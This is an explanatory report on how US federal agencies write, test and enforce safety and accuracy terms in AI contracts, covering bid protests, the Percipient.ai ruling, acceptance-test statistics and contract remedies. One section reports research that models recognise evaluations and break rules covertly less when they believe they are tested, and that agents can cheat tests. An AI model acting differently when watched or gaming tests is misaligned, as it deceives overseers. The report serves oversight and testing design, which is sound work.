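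Even with these limits, about one in five of the cases GAO closed in fiscal 2025 (359 of 1,737) fell under its authority over task orders (GAO, 2025).

### How often protests succeed

GAO's headline figures suggest that most protests fail, but also that most achieve something. The table uses data from Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025).

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
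|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 2,025 | 1,803 | 1,688 |
| Cases decided on the merits | 608 | 386 | 380 |
| Cases sustained | 188 | 61 | 53 |
| Sustain rate | 31% | 16% | 14% |
| Effectiveness rate | 57% | 52% | 52% |

In fiscal 2025, GAO sustained 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, a sustain rate of 14%. The effectiveness rate covers all 1,737 closed cases and counts any relief from the agency, including changes the agency made voluntarily before GAO ruled. That rate was 52%, so about 900 cases ended in some relief, and in roughly 850 of them the agency acted without a ruling against it.

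Agencies tend to correct their weakest cases early, so the protests that reach a decision are mostly ones the agencies expect to win. The 52% does not mean that protesters won half the disputed contracts, because a company may file several cases over one purchase, and an agency that evaluates the offers again often chooses the same winner. The high sustain rate in 2023 came largely from many protests over a single information technology contract at a health agency.

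Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report* (2025) attributes the 2025 drop in filings mainly to procurement changes early that year, which reduced the number of new contracts. In the latest available comparison, protests at the court rose from 169 in fiscal 2023 to 266 in fiscal 2024, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*.

Agencies nearly always follow GAO's recommendations, and GAO found no case in fiscal 2026 of an agency failing to carry one out fully. If GAO sustained a protest over a safety term, it would usually recommend that the agency reevaluate the offers or correct the solicitation. It would not order the agency to buy the safest product.

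### Percipient.ai and the geospatial agency

The most important recent ruling on who can protest arose from an AI purchase. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and other visual intelligence, issued a solicitation for a project called SAFFIRE. A single contractor would build a repository for storing and sharing data and provide computer vision, which is AI that interprets images and video.

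Percipient.ai sold a computer vision product called Mirage but could not build the repository. It did not bid, and it did not claim to have sought a partner for a joint offer. The solicitation required the winner to use commercial products to the maximum extent practicable, so Percipient waited for the winner to look for such products.

In January 2021 NGA gave CACI, a large defence contractor, the contract and a task order to develop and deliver the computer vision system. Percipient asked NGA to evaluate Mirage, and NGA sent it to CACI. CACI saw a demonstration but did not evaluate Mirage further. NGA then borrowed Mirage and tested it. Percipient says NGA examined it as a machine-learning platform, when the contract called for a tool that analysts could use.

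Percipient's lawyers describe the results more favourably in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Hume and Kaplan, 2025), quoting a finding that Mirage "meets all of NGA's analytic transformation requirements". They say CACI nevertheless began building its own system without the market research the law required. No court has decided whether that account is right, because the case never got past the question of whether Percipient could sue.

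The company sued in January 2023 under the commercial preference, which continues to apply after award. An agency must require its prime contractors to use commercial components where practicable, and on large non-commercial contracts it must make sure they do market research. These duties mainly protect companies that hope to become subcontractors.

The Court of Federal Claims first let the case proceed, reasoning that the law's guarantee to commercial suppliers "would become illusory" if they could not sue. In May 2023 it reconsidered and dismissed the case because of the restriction on protests over task orders.

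In June 2024 a Federal Circuit panel reversed that dismissal by two votes to one. It held that Percipient was objecting to NGA's later conduct, not to the task order itself. It also held that a commercial supplier could sue if there was a substantial chance that the agency would have acquired the supplier's product if the agency had obeyed the law. Judge Clevenger dissented, predicting "an enormous impact on government procurements". In November 2024 the full court granted the government's request to hear the case and vacated the panel's decision.

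The dispute before the full court concerned one sentence in the law on protests. The sentence allows an "interested party", a term it does not define, to object to a solicitation, to an actual or proposed award, or to "any alleged violation of statute or regulation in connection with a procurement". Percipient relied on the last category.

On 28 August 2025 the full court ruled against Percipient by seven votes to four. Judge Hughes reasoned that a phrase used once in a sentence should have one meaning throughout that sentence. He took the meaning from the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, whose definition covers an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest that the award would affect. An expert panel had recommended that definition to Congress in 1993, and Hughes found no sign that Congress wanted a broader one when it wrote the current law in 1996. Fed Circuit Blog's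 *En Banc Activity / Opinions* (2025) explains that he still saw a use for the last category, because a bidder can invoke it for violations other than a defective solicitation or award.

Judge Stoll dissented, joined by Chief Judge Moore, who had written *CGI Federal*, and Judges Lourie and Taranto. She also proposed a single definition, under which a party qualifies if the challenged action would affect its direct economic interest. Who qualifies would therefore depend on the action. For example, a would-be bidder has an interest in the solicitation, and a commercial supplier has one in a duty to consider commercial products. She argued that the 1984 definition was a poor guide to who should qualify because it came from a law that did not cover the category Percipient was using.

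The dissent better explains why Congress would impose duties that begin after award. A company like Percipient may have nothing to protest before then, since SAFFIRE's solicitation required the winner to use commercial products. But the majority's rule is easier to apply and prevents suppliers from suing over a prime contractor's purchasing decisions throughout a long contract. It also encourages specialists to find a partner and bid, although a small AI company may have little influence over whom a large contractor chooses.

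Percipient asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling in October 2025. The docket, *Percipient.ai, Inc., Petitioner v. United States, et al* (2025), lists supporting briefs from Palantir, Members of Congress and several groups of commercial technology suppliers. The government and CACI opposed review, and the Court declined to hear the case on 12 January 2026. Washington Technology's *Supreme Court lets stand ruling that blocks subcontractors from protesting* (2026) described the case as an unsuccessful attempt to repeat Palantir's strategy. Palantir had challenged the Army's solicitation itself, so its right to sue was much clearer.

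The refusal leaves the Federal Circuit's rule in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agrees with it. Appeals in court protests all go to the Federal Circuit, so another appeals court is unlikely to issue a conflicting ruling for the justices to resolve. Congress could change the rule by defining "interested party" more broadly.

### Changes to a contract after award

A rival ordinarily can't protest when an agency modifies a contract, as Ask Sage found when it challenged the OneGov deals. GAO and the court make an exception when the change goes so far beyond the original competition that it is in effect a new contract.

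In *AT&T Communications v. Wiltel* (1993), the Federal Circuit asked whether a modification materially departed from what the parties had competed for. GSA had added faster circuits to a telephone and data contract, and the court found that bidders should have expected such improvements. GAO uses a similar test, comparing the type of work, the cost and the length of the contract before and after the change.

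Removing a duty can also change a contract too much. In *Poly-Pacific Technologies* (2005), a contractor supplied plastic grit for stripping paint and had to recycle the used material. The agency later let the contractor dispose of it instead. GAO sustained a rival's protest because the recycling requirement had shaped the original competition. That reasoning applies well to safety terms, which can raise a bidder's costs or discourage it from bidding.

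Suppose the benefits agency rejects Vendor C for scoring 93%, buys from B, and deletes the accuracy requirement six weeks later. C would then have a serious complaint, since its quotation was $1.5 million lower and it lost only because of that requirement. If the agency instead gives B an extra month to repair the assistant after a failed quarterly test, it is probably just administering the contract.

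C's complaint would be even stronger if emails showed that the agency had planned the deletion before it placed the order, because an agency may not award a contract on one set of terms while intending to change them materially afterwards. But C might not find out about the deletion, since agencies rarely publish modifications in enough detail to reveal a relaxed safety term. C would have only 10 days to file a protest with GAO once it knew or should have known about the deletion.

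### Who can object when an agency waives a safety term

The table covers an order that is otherwise open to protest.

| What the agency does | Who can protest |
|---|---|
| Omits a safety term that the law requires | A prospective bidder, if the omission harms its chance to compete |
| Waives the term for the winner | A losing bidder that had a substantial chance of winning |
| Relaxes the term after award | A company that could compete for the work, if the change exceeds the contract's scope |
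| Ignores a breach | Nobody |

Companies that sell safety tools or testing services have little ability to protest when an agency doesn't enforce a safety requirement. If an order requires the prime contractor to hire an independent tester and the agency quietly lets the contractor skip the test, the testing company loses a sale. But after *Percipient.ai*, it can't protest unless it was also an actual or prospective bidder for the order. The 2024 panel's rule might not have helped it either, because that rule concerned suppliers who relied on the commercial preference.

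A developer that sells its model only through resellers faces the same obstacle, even if it knows that a rival's model failed the agency's test. A reseller that bid on the order could protest, but it may choose not to because it also sells the rival's model.

Members of the public can't protest at all. The full court's account of *Heyer Products v. United States* (1956), included in the appendix to Percipient's petition, shows how this came about. Heyer, a low bidder, believed the government had rejected its bid in retaliation. The 1956 court acknowledged that bidders could not sue to enforce most bidding laws because those laws existed "for the benefit of the public". But it let Heyer seek damages on the theory that the government had implicitly promised to consider every bid honestly.

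In *Scanwell Laboratories v. Shaffer* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington widened losing bidders' rights by letting them challenge unlawful awards in district court, partly because their suits would also protect the public interest. Congress ended the district courts' authority over bid protests in 2001, and the Federal Circuit adopted the bidder-only definition that year in *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States*. The court turned away federal workers and their unions, who were challenging a decision to give the workers' jobs to a contractor.

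A claimant whose benefits depend on the assistant has a less direct economic interest in the contract than those workers had. She can appeal the decision on her own claim and complain to the agency's inspector general or Congress. None of these routes lets her demand that the agency retest the assistant or enforce the 95% mark.

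## Checking whether the system meets the term

Competitors can rarely object when an assistant stops meeting its accuracy requirement, so the benefits agency has to detect the failure itself. It also has to prove the failure, but the contractor or the model's developer controls much of the evidence.

### Sources of evidence

| Method | Access it needs | Who controls that access |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | The assistant as caseworkers will use it, test cases and an answer key | The contractor controls the assistant; the agency holds the cases and key |
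| Repeat test after a model change | The new model while the old one still runs | The developer, often through a reseller |
| Logs | Each question and answer, the model version and the documents consulted | The agency for what caseworkers see; the contractor or developer for the rest |
| Incident reports | Knowledge of failures | Caseworkers for wrong answers; the contractor for faults on its own systems |
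| Supplier attestation | A signed statement of compliance | The contractor and its subcontractors |
| Outside evaluation | The model, and sometimes details of its training and filters | The developer, unless the contract guarantees access |

An acceptance test gives the agency the most leverage because it happens before the agency accepts the product. The agency should run its 2,000 cases through an ordinary caseworker account. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that contractors must provide guidance and technical capability when compliance depends on how someone configures the model. If the assistant fails, the contractor may blame a setting the agency chose, and the agency can check its record of the settings to see whether that is plausible.

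GSA's AI clause addresses repeat testing through its overlap periods and notice duty. Zava adds that a notice of a harmful change must describe the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it, and the negative effects the contractor found. The agency can use the notice to decide where to look first, but it still needs its own test because the contractor may have used easier questions.

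Logs let the agency reconstruct a bad answer months later. GSA's clause requires action summaries, which contractors must offer through a documented interface that other software can query, along with an audit trail for administrators. The agency should copy these records to its own systems every week, because otherwise the contractor would hold the main evidence in any dispute.

Incident reports are harder to interpret. If caseworkers' reports of wrong answers fall from 40 a month to 10, the assistant may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its answers. The agency can find out which by having a benefits specialist review a random sample of real answers each month.

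An attestation takes little work to produce, and for some promises, such as not training on agency data, it may be the only practical evidence. Under GSA's clause, a prime contractor can use its subcontractors' attestations to demonstrate compliance. A false attestation can create legal liability, but the agency needs other evidence to show that it is false.

An outside evaluator can supply expertise that the agency lacks. GAO found that the Army had bought test and evaluation services for Project Linchpin, its programme to build shared AI infrastructure. The benefits agency should hire the evaluator itself, because an evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The agency should also write the evaluator's access into the order.

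### A fall from 95% to 91%

Suppose the assistant scored 95% at acceptance. Six months later the developer updates the model, and the agency runs the test again. The assistant now gets 1,820 of 2,000 cases right, or 91%. The contractor argues that the assistant has not gotten worse and that the agency happened to draw hard cases.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary by chance if the agency drew a new random set of cases each time. For a true accuracy of *p* and a test of *n* cases, it is:

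√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The contractor says that true accuracy is still 95%, so the agency can use that figure:

- **2,000 cases:** √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0049, or about 0.5 percentage points
- **100 cases:** √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) = 0.0218, or about 2.2 percentage points

In a test of 2,000 cases, a fall from 95% to 91% accuracy is about eight standard errors and would almost never happen by chance. In a test of 100 cases, the same fall is less than two standard errors. An assistant that was still 95% accurate would get 91 or fewer right in about one such test in 16, so the contractor could reasonably dispute the result. A score of 91 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 84% to 96%, while 1,820 out of 2,000 narrows the range to about 90% to 92%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

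The wording of the term also affects the calculation. The benefits agency's order sets a fixed mark, so only the new score is uncertain. If the order instead prohibited a decline from the previous version, both scores would be uncertain. With two separate samples of 2,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, so a four-point fall would still be clear. With two samples of 100, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, and the same fall would be weak evidence of a real decline.

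The agency can learn more by comparing the answers one by one, because nearly all the cases are the same in both tests. Suppose 110 answers changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, a net loss of 80. The contractor would have to explain why almost four times as many answers got worse as got better. The agency should read those 110 answers before it accuses anyone. If most of them concern one new income rule, the cause may be an outdated manual that the agency itself supplied.

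A stronger objection than bad luck is that the formula assumes the cases are independent. If the agency had written 200 situations in ten wordings each, and the assistant always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the test would be only as informative as one with 200 cases. The standard error would rise to about 1.5 points, and the fall would be 2.6 standard errors, which is still strong evidence but leaves more room for argument. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the order should also specify how many runs count and how the agency will combine them, so that neither side can choose the run it prefers.

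Small tests are still useful as an alarm. If the agency tests only once a quarter, a fall in accuracy to 91% could go undetected for 13 weeks and, at 200,000 questions a year, cause about 2,000 extra wrong answers. The agency could also run 100 random cases each week and investigate whenever the assistant gets nine or more wrong. That would catch such a fall about 55% of the time in any one week and 91% of the time within three weeks. It would also produce about three false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to the full test before any penalty.

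### Who does the testing

The government's best-known AI testers work at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) centre that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

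By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

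The benefits agency needs different information from what this work provides. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps it learn what an attacker could do but not how the assistant behaves for a caseworker. NIST does not list acceptance tests for other agencies' contracts among the centre's duties. The agency can make more use of the centre's guidelines and test methods than of its results.

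GSA has a testing programme closer to ordinary purchasing. Its USAi platform gives agencies access to several companies' models. GSA officials told GAO that they run the same performance tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. The scores could help the benefits agency decide which products to try, but they would be weak evidence of a breach because they don't measure how well the assistant applies this agency's eligibility rules.

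That leaves agencies' own technical staff, who are in short supply. Officials at all five agencies GAO examined said limited access to technical experts made it harder to buy AI. The closest real counterpart to the hypothetical assistant is the Department of Veterans Affairs' Automated Decision Support, which helps assess benefit claims. The department's officials struggled to write criteria for choosing its vendor because they lacked technical expertise. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed work on a system that detects unusual network activity.

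Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies reported whether contractors were involved. Agencies therefore rely on outside companies for AI systems that they have few people to check.

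### What auditors and inventories show

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counted 445 of them as high-impact and found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk-management information. Missing information doesn't prove that no tests were run, but an agency will have trouble using test results to enforce a contract if it can't produce them.

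For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters checked who had met OMB's April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI by contacting 28 agencies and comparing their answers with the published inventories:

- Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.
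- Labor reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

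FedScoop identified only one formal waiver in use, for a document search tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the waiver was apparently unnecessary.

Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. According to Brookings, agencies downgraded 32 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories that they had flagged as affecting rights or safety. In more than half of these cases, they explained that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Some of these changes may be correct, since OMB had narrowed the definition. But reclassification ends the duty to test and, unlike a waiver, doesn't require annual recertification, so a low number of waivers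 is weak evidence of compliance.

Inspectors general have found larger gaps than the inventories suggest. The Agriculture Department's inspector general concluded that the department had put adopting AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance controls (USDA OIG, 2026). ExecutiveGov reported that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses lacked authorisation to operate. The department also missed the April deadline and tracked its AI through annual self-reporting, which the inspector general warned "can create a false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

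The Department of Veterans Affairs shows why self-reports need checking. FedScoop reported that the department's inspector general found that clinical staff had received AI chat tools without proper oversight and that the department had limited ability to monitor errors. An earlier memo, described in FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, found no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI in the department's health system. The review ended in February 2026, so the department may have fixed some of these problems before it reported compliance in April.

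A buyer can't monitor a system that is missing from its records. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left out of its inventory several contracted AI tools that help build criminal cases. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

The Defense Department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found collaboration and workforce problems in the department's programme for responsible AI. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across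 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten hand-picked cases can't establish how common these problems are, but a monitoring term would do little to constrain a contractor if nobody at the agency knew who was responsible for monitoring.

Agencies also lose what they learn. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials recorded no lessons from it, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. GAO studied purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically collected such lessons. All four agreed to start. A shared collection of test terms and results would help the next agency avoid writing its terms from scratch.

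### Hidden changes, recognised tests and leaked questions

Most agencies use models that run on someone else's servers, so they see the answers but not the software. A supplier can change the model, its standing instructions, its filters or the hardware without changing the product's name.

Such changes can be accidental. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem. A contractual duty to announce planned changes would not have helped, because the faults were unplanned, but weekly tests by the buyer might have revealed the drop in quality.

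*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) checked whether companies hosting Meta's open-weight Llama models were serving the models Meta had published. At 11 of 31 services, the outputs differed statistically from those of the original weights. Such a difference doesn't necessarily make answers worse, but it could invalidate an earlier test. An agency that uses a closed model has no original copy to compare against, but it can save the answers from its acceptance test and look for a shift in later answers.

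Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human judges. More recent models are probably better at this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

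This problem is more serious for limits on behaviour than for accuracy. A model that can apply an income rule in a test will usually apply it for a caseworker too, but a test of whether an AI agent opens files without permission may make the agent look safer than it is. The benefits agency can make its tests harder to recognise by putting invented claimants into the ordinary workflow, with payments blocked. It can also compare test scores with its specialists' review of real answers. If the assistant scores 95% on the test and 88% in a large enough review, the agency has reason to distrust the test.

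Another weakness of published tests is that their questions and answers can end up in training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam studied a popular benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. They gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but at most 53% of the time on software outside it, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. AI agents can also cheat during a test, and NIST's centre has published research on how they do it.

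The benefits agency's private cases avoid most of this, but they become less private with use because every test sends the questions to the supplier's servers. The contract forbids the supplier from training on them, but the agency can't observe the training. It could therefore hold back 500 similar cases that it has never sent to any supplier. If the assistant later scored 95% on the 2,000 familiar cases and 91% on the 500 reserved ones, the gap would be nearly three standard errors, and the agency would have good reason to replace the test and ask the supplier for an explanation.

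### What an acceptance test can cover

An agency can write a safety property as an acceptance test if it can define a failure, produce the relevant conditions and run enough cases. For other properties, it has to require the supplier to follow a process or disclose information.

| Safety property | Form of the term today |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on defined kinds of case | Acceptance test with a minimum score |
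| Recognising that a file lacks a necessary fact | Acceptance test with its own minimum score |
| The same answer when only the claimant's name or sex changes | Acceptance test using matched pairs of cases |
| Resistance to known attacks, such as instructions hidden in a letter | Acceptance test using a fixed set of attacks |
| Resistance to new attacks | Duty to run regular attack exercises and fix faults by a deadline |
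| No training on agency data | Ban, backed by attestations and deletion records |
| No hidden malicious behaviour in the model | Duty to disclose its origin and follow security controls |
| Safety of future versions | Duty to give notice and access, followed by a new test |

Severe but rare failures are the hardest to place in this table. Suppose the agency tests 2,000 times whether the assistant reveals another claimant's records and finds no leaks. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.15%. At 200,000 questions a year, the assistant could still leak records up to 300 times. To lower that limit to three leaks a year, the agency would need about 200,000 clean tests. Software can run and mark that many if leaks are easy to detect. For example, the agency could plant invented names in other claimants'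 files and search the answers for them. If leaks can't be detected this easily, the agency also needs technical barriers, such as blocking the assistant from opening any file except the current claimant's.

Process duties give weaker assurance than test scores because a supplier can follow every step and still deliver an unsafe system. But breaches of them are often easier to prove. The agency may never be able to show that a model contains no hidden behaviour, but it can easily show that the supplier missed a monthly attack exercise or delivered its report three weeks late.

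## Acting on a breach

The benefits agency has a range of remedies once it can prove that its assistant has fallen to 91%. The mild ones are quick and need little evidence. The severe ones can cost the contractor more than the order is worth, but they can take years, and officials outside the agency control some of them.

### The remedies in order of severity

| Remedy | Who decides | What the government must show | How the contractor can respond |
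|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Contracting officer | The product misses a requirement | Repair it, or claim the price |
| Withheld payment | Contracting officer | The work is not acceptable, or a term allows withholding | Claim the money, with interest |
| Cure notice | Contracting officer | A specific failure | Fix it or dispute it in writing |
| Suspended use | The agency | Nothing, under GSA's AI clause | Claim payment for the idle period |
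| Termination for cause | Contracting officer | A default without a valid excuse | Appeal to a board or court |
| Damages | Contracting officer, in a final decision | A breach, the loss and the link between them | Appeal to a board or court |
| Poor performance record | The agency's assessing official | A fair and accurate rating | Comment, seek internal review, then file a claim |
| Suspension or debarment | The agency's suspending and debarring official | Evidence that the company is not responsible enough to hold contracts | Object in writing, then sue in federal district court |
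| False Claims Act liability | The Justice Department or a whistleblower sues; a court decides | A knowing and material falsehood | Defend the case in federal district court |

An agency can reject work, withhold payment, issue a cure notice or suspend use without ending the order. The standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, lets the agency demand a repair at no extra charge, or seek a lower price if a repair won't work. After acceptance, the agency must use these rights within a reasonable time after it found, or should have found, the defect. If it leaves the results of a failed quarterly test unread for six months, it may lose its claim to a refund.

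Withholding payment puts pressure on the contractor within weeks. If the contractor bills the $12 million order in equal monthly amounts over three years, each invoice is worth about $333,000. But if the agency has agreed to pay a year in advance, it has little to withhold.

A cure notice describes the failure and gives the contractor time to fix it, normally at least ten days. The contracting officer must send one before ending a commercial contract for any reason except late delivery. The benefits agency's order allows 30 days for repairs after a failed test, so the cure notice should also give 30 days.

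The agency should also send the notice promptly. In *DeVito v. United States* (1969), the Court of Claims held that the government can lose its right to terminate over a missed delivery date if it lets the contractor keep working in reliance on its silence. A contractor could make a similar argument if the agency had ignored a missed accuracy mark for three quarters.

Suspending use protects claimants while the two sides argue about the cause of the failure. GSA's clause doesn't require the agency to prove a breach before suspending.

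Damages are harder to collect. Unless the contractor has given an express warranty, the standard commercial clause excludes liability for consequential damages (indirect losses) caused by defects in accepted items. Based on the agency's estimate of what errors cost, a quarter at 91% accuracy leads to about $80,000 in wrong payments, and the agency would probably have to absorb that loss.

Agencies also rate contractors in a government-wide database that other agencies consult before choosing suppliers. A bad rating can seriously hurt a reseller that depends on federal sales. But the rating goes to the prime contractor, so the developer of the faulty model may keep a clean record.

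Suspension and debarment bar a company from new contracts across the executive branch. A suspension usually lasts while the government investigates, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. Both are meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a company can often avoid debarment by replacing the managers responsible and tightening its controls. One failed accuracy test would rarely justify either. Separate powers let the government exclude suppliers because of supply-chain risks.

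### Appeals under the Contract Disputes Act

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs most disputes over the contract itself. A contractor that wants withheld money paid sends the contracting officer a written claim for a specific amount. If the claim exceeds $100,000, the contractor must certify that it is accurate and made in good faith. The officer has 60 days to decide or, for a claim that size, to set a reasonable date for a decision. If the officer misses the deadline, the contractor can treat the claim as denied.

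The contractor then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either one will look at the evidence afresh, so it will want to see the test cases, the answers and the marking rules, and will give little weight to the officer's opinion of the assistant. When the agency demands money from the contractor, its officer must also issue a final decision, which the contractor can appeal in the same way. Commercial contractors must keep performing while a dispute is pending, so caseworkers shouldn't lose the assistant just because the contractor has filed a claim.

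A contracting officer can't settle a claim that involves fraud. An officer who suspects that the contractor invented its test scores has to refer the matter to investigators and can't accept a lower price instead. The government can bring fraud counterclaims in the Court of Federal Claims but not before a board of contract appeals, so a contractor that fears one has good reason to choose a board.

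The Act generally doesn't cover other transactions. If the Defense Department buys an AI prototype through one, the parties have to write their own dispute procedure.

### Termination for cause or for convenience

When an agency terminates for cause, it owes nothing for work it hasn't accepted and can charge the contractor the extra cost of a replacement. It can also recover decommissioning costs, which GSA's clause caps at 25%. That cap is $3 million on the benefits agency's order and 25 cents on a $1 OneGov deal.

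The government must prove the default. In *J.D. Hedin Construction v. United States* (1969), the Court of Claims called termination for default "a drastic sanction" that needs solid evidence. The contractor might argue that the agency supplied an outdated manual, marked the answers wrongly or changed the settings. If the contractor wins, the termination becomes one for convenience.

Such cases can last decades. The Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth attack aircraft for default in January 1991, and its dispute with the two contractors ended only with a settlement in 2014. A dispute over a $12 million software order should be much shorter, but it could easily continue after the order would have ended.

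Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract without proving fault, and a contractor can rarely defeat it without showing bad faith or an abuse of discretion. Under the standard commercial clause, the agency pays the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable charges from the termination, but not the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work. For non-commercial contracts, *Part 49* (2025) of the FAR sets out a longer process with settlement proposals and inventory schedules. The details may change, since Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reported that the first proposed rules of the FAR overhaul cover terminations.

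Suppose the benefits agency ends the order after one year, with $8 million of work remaining. A replacement for the last two years costs $9 million, moving the data and removing the old system cost $600,000, and the contractor has $200,000 in termination charges.

| Outcome | Money between the agency and the old contractor |
|---|---|
| Termination for cause, upheld | Contractor owes $1.6 million |
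| Termination for cause, overturned | Agency owes $200,000, plus its own legal costs |
| Termination for convenience | Agency owes $200,000 |

Terminating for convenience therefore costs the agency $1.8 million more than a successful termination for cause, mostly in money it never tries to recover. It also gives other agencies less warning, because no default goes on file. Still, an official who needs a working assistant next month may reasonably choose convenience. The agency could have avoided the choice by ordering one year with two optional years, since it can decline an option without terminating anything.

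### False claims, knowledge and materiality

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army. The Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment or uses a false record to get one paid. On an AI order, the claim would usually be an invoice, and the false record might be a test report or a signed statement that the contractor had not trained models on agency data.

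A missed target is not fraud by itself. If a contractor honestly expects 95% accuracy, gets 91% and tells the agency, it has breached the contract but has not lied. Whether a claim can be proved false also depends on its wording. A report of 1,900 correct answers is plainly false if the real number was 1,820, but a claim to have made "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy is much harder to disprove.

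**Knowledge.** The government doesn't have to prove that the contractor intended to cheat. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) explains that "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor that certifies a score without running the test could be liable. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it made the claim. If the contractor's staff understood "correct answer" as the agency did, a different reading that its lawyers thought of later is no defense.

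Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect AI suppliers to argue that nobody at the company knew about a fault because it arose as the model drifted. They also warn that the model may no longer exist in the same form by the time of a lawsuit. A contract can reduce both problems. If the order requires the contractor to test every update and keep the results, a lawyer can find out who saw the 91% result and what that person told the agency.

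**Materiality.** The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager on Medicaid in Massachusetts died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents alleged that the clinic had billed for therapy and other services while its staff lacked the required licences and supervision.

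The Supreme Court unanimously held that a bill can be fraudulent without containing an explicit lie. If it describes specific services but conceals a failure to meet an important requirement, it can be a misleading half-truth. But the Court called the materiality standard "demanding" and gave several guides for applying it:

- Labelling a requirement as a condition of payment is relevant but does not settle the question.
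- Evidence that the government usually refuses to pay over the same kind of violation supports materiality.
- If the government pays a particular claim in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.
- Minor violations are not material.

OMB's instruction to label the unbiased AI requirements as material to payment therefore helps the government but is not decisive. How agencies respond to violations will matter more. If they always keep paying, a supplier can cite that history as evidence that the requirements are not material.

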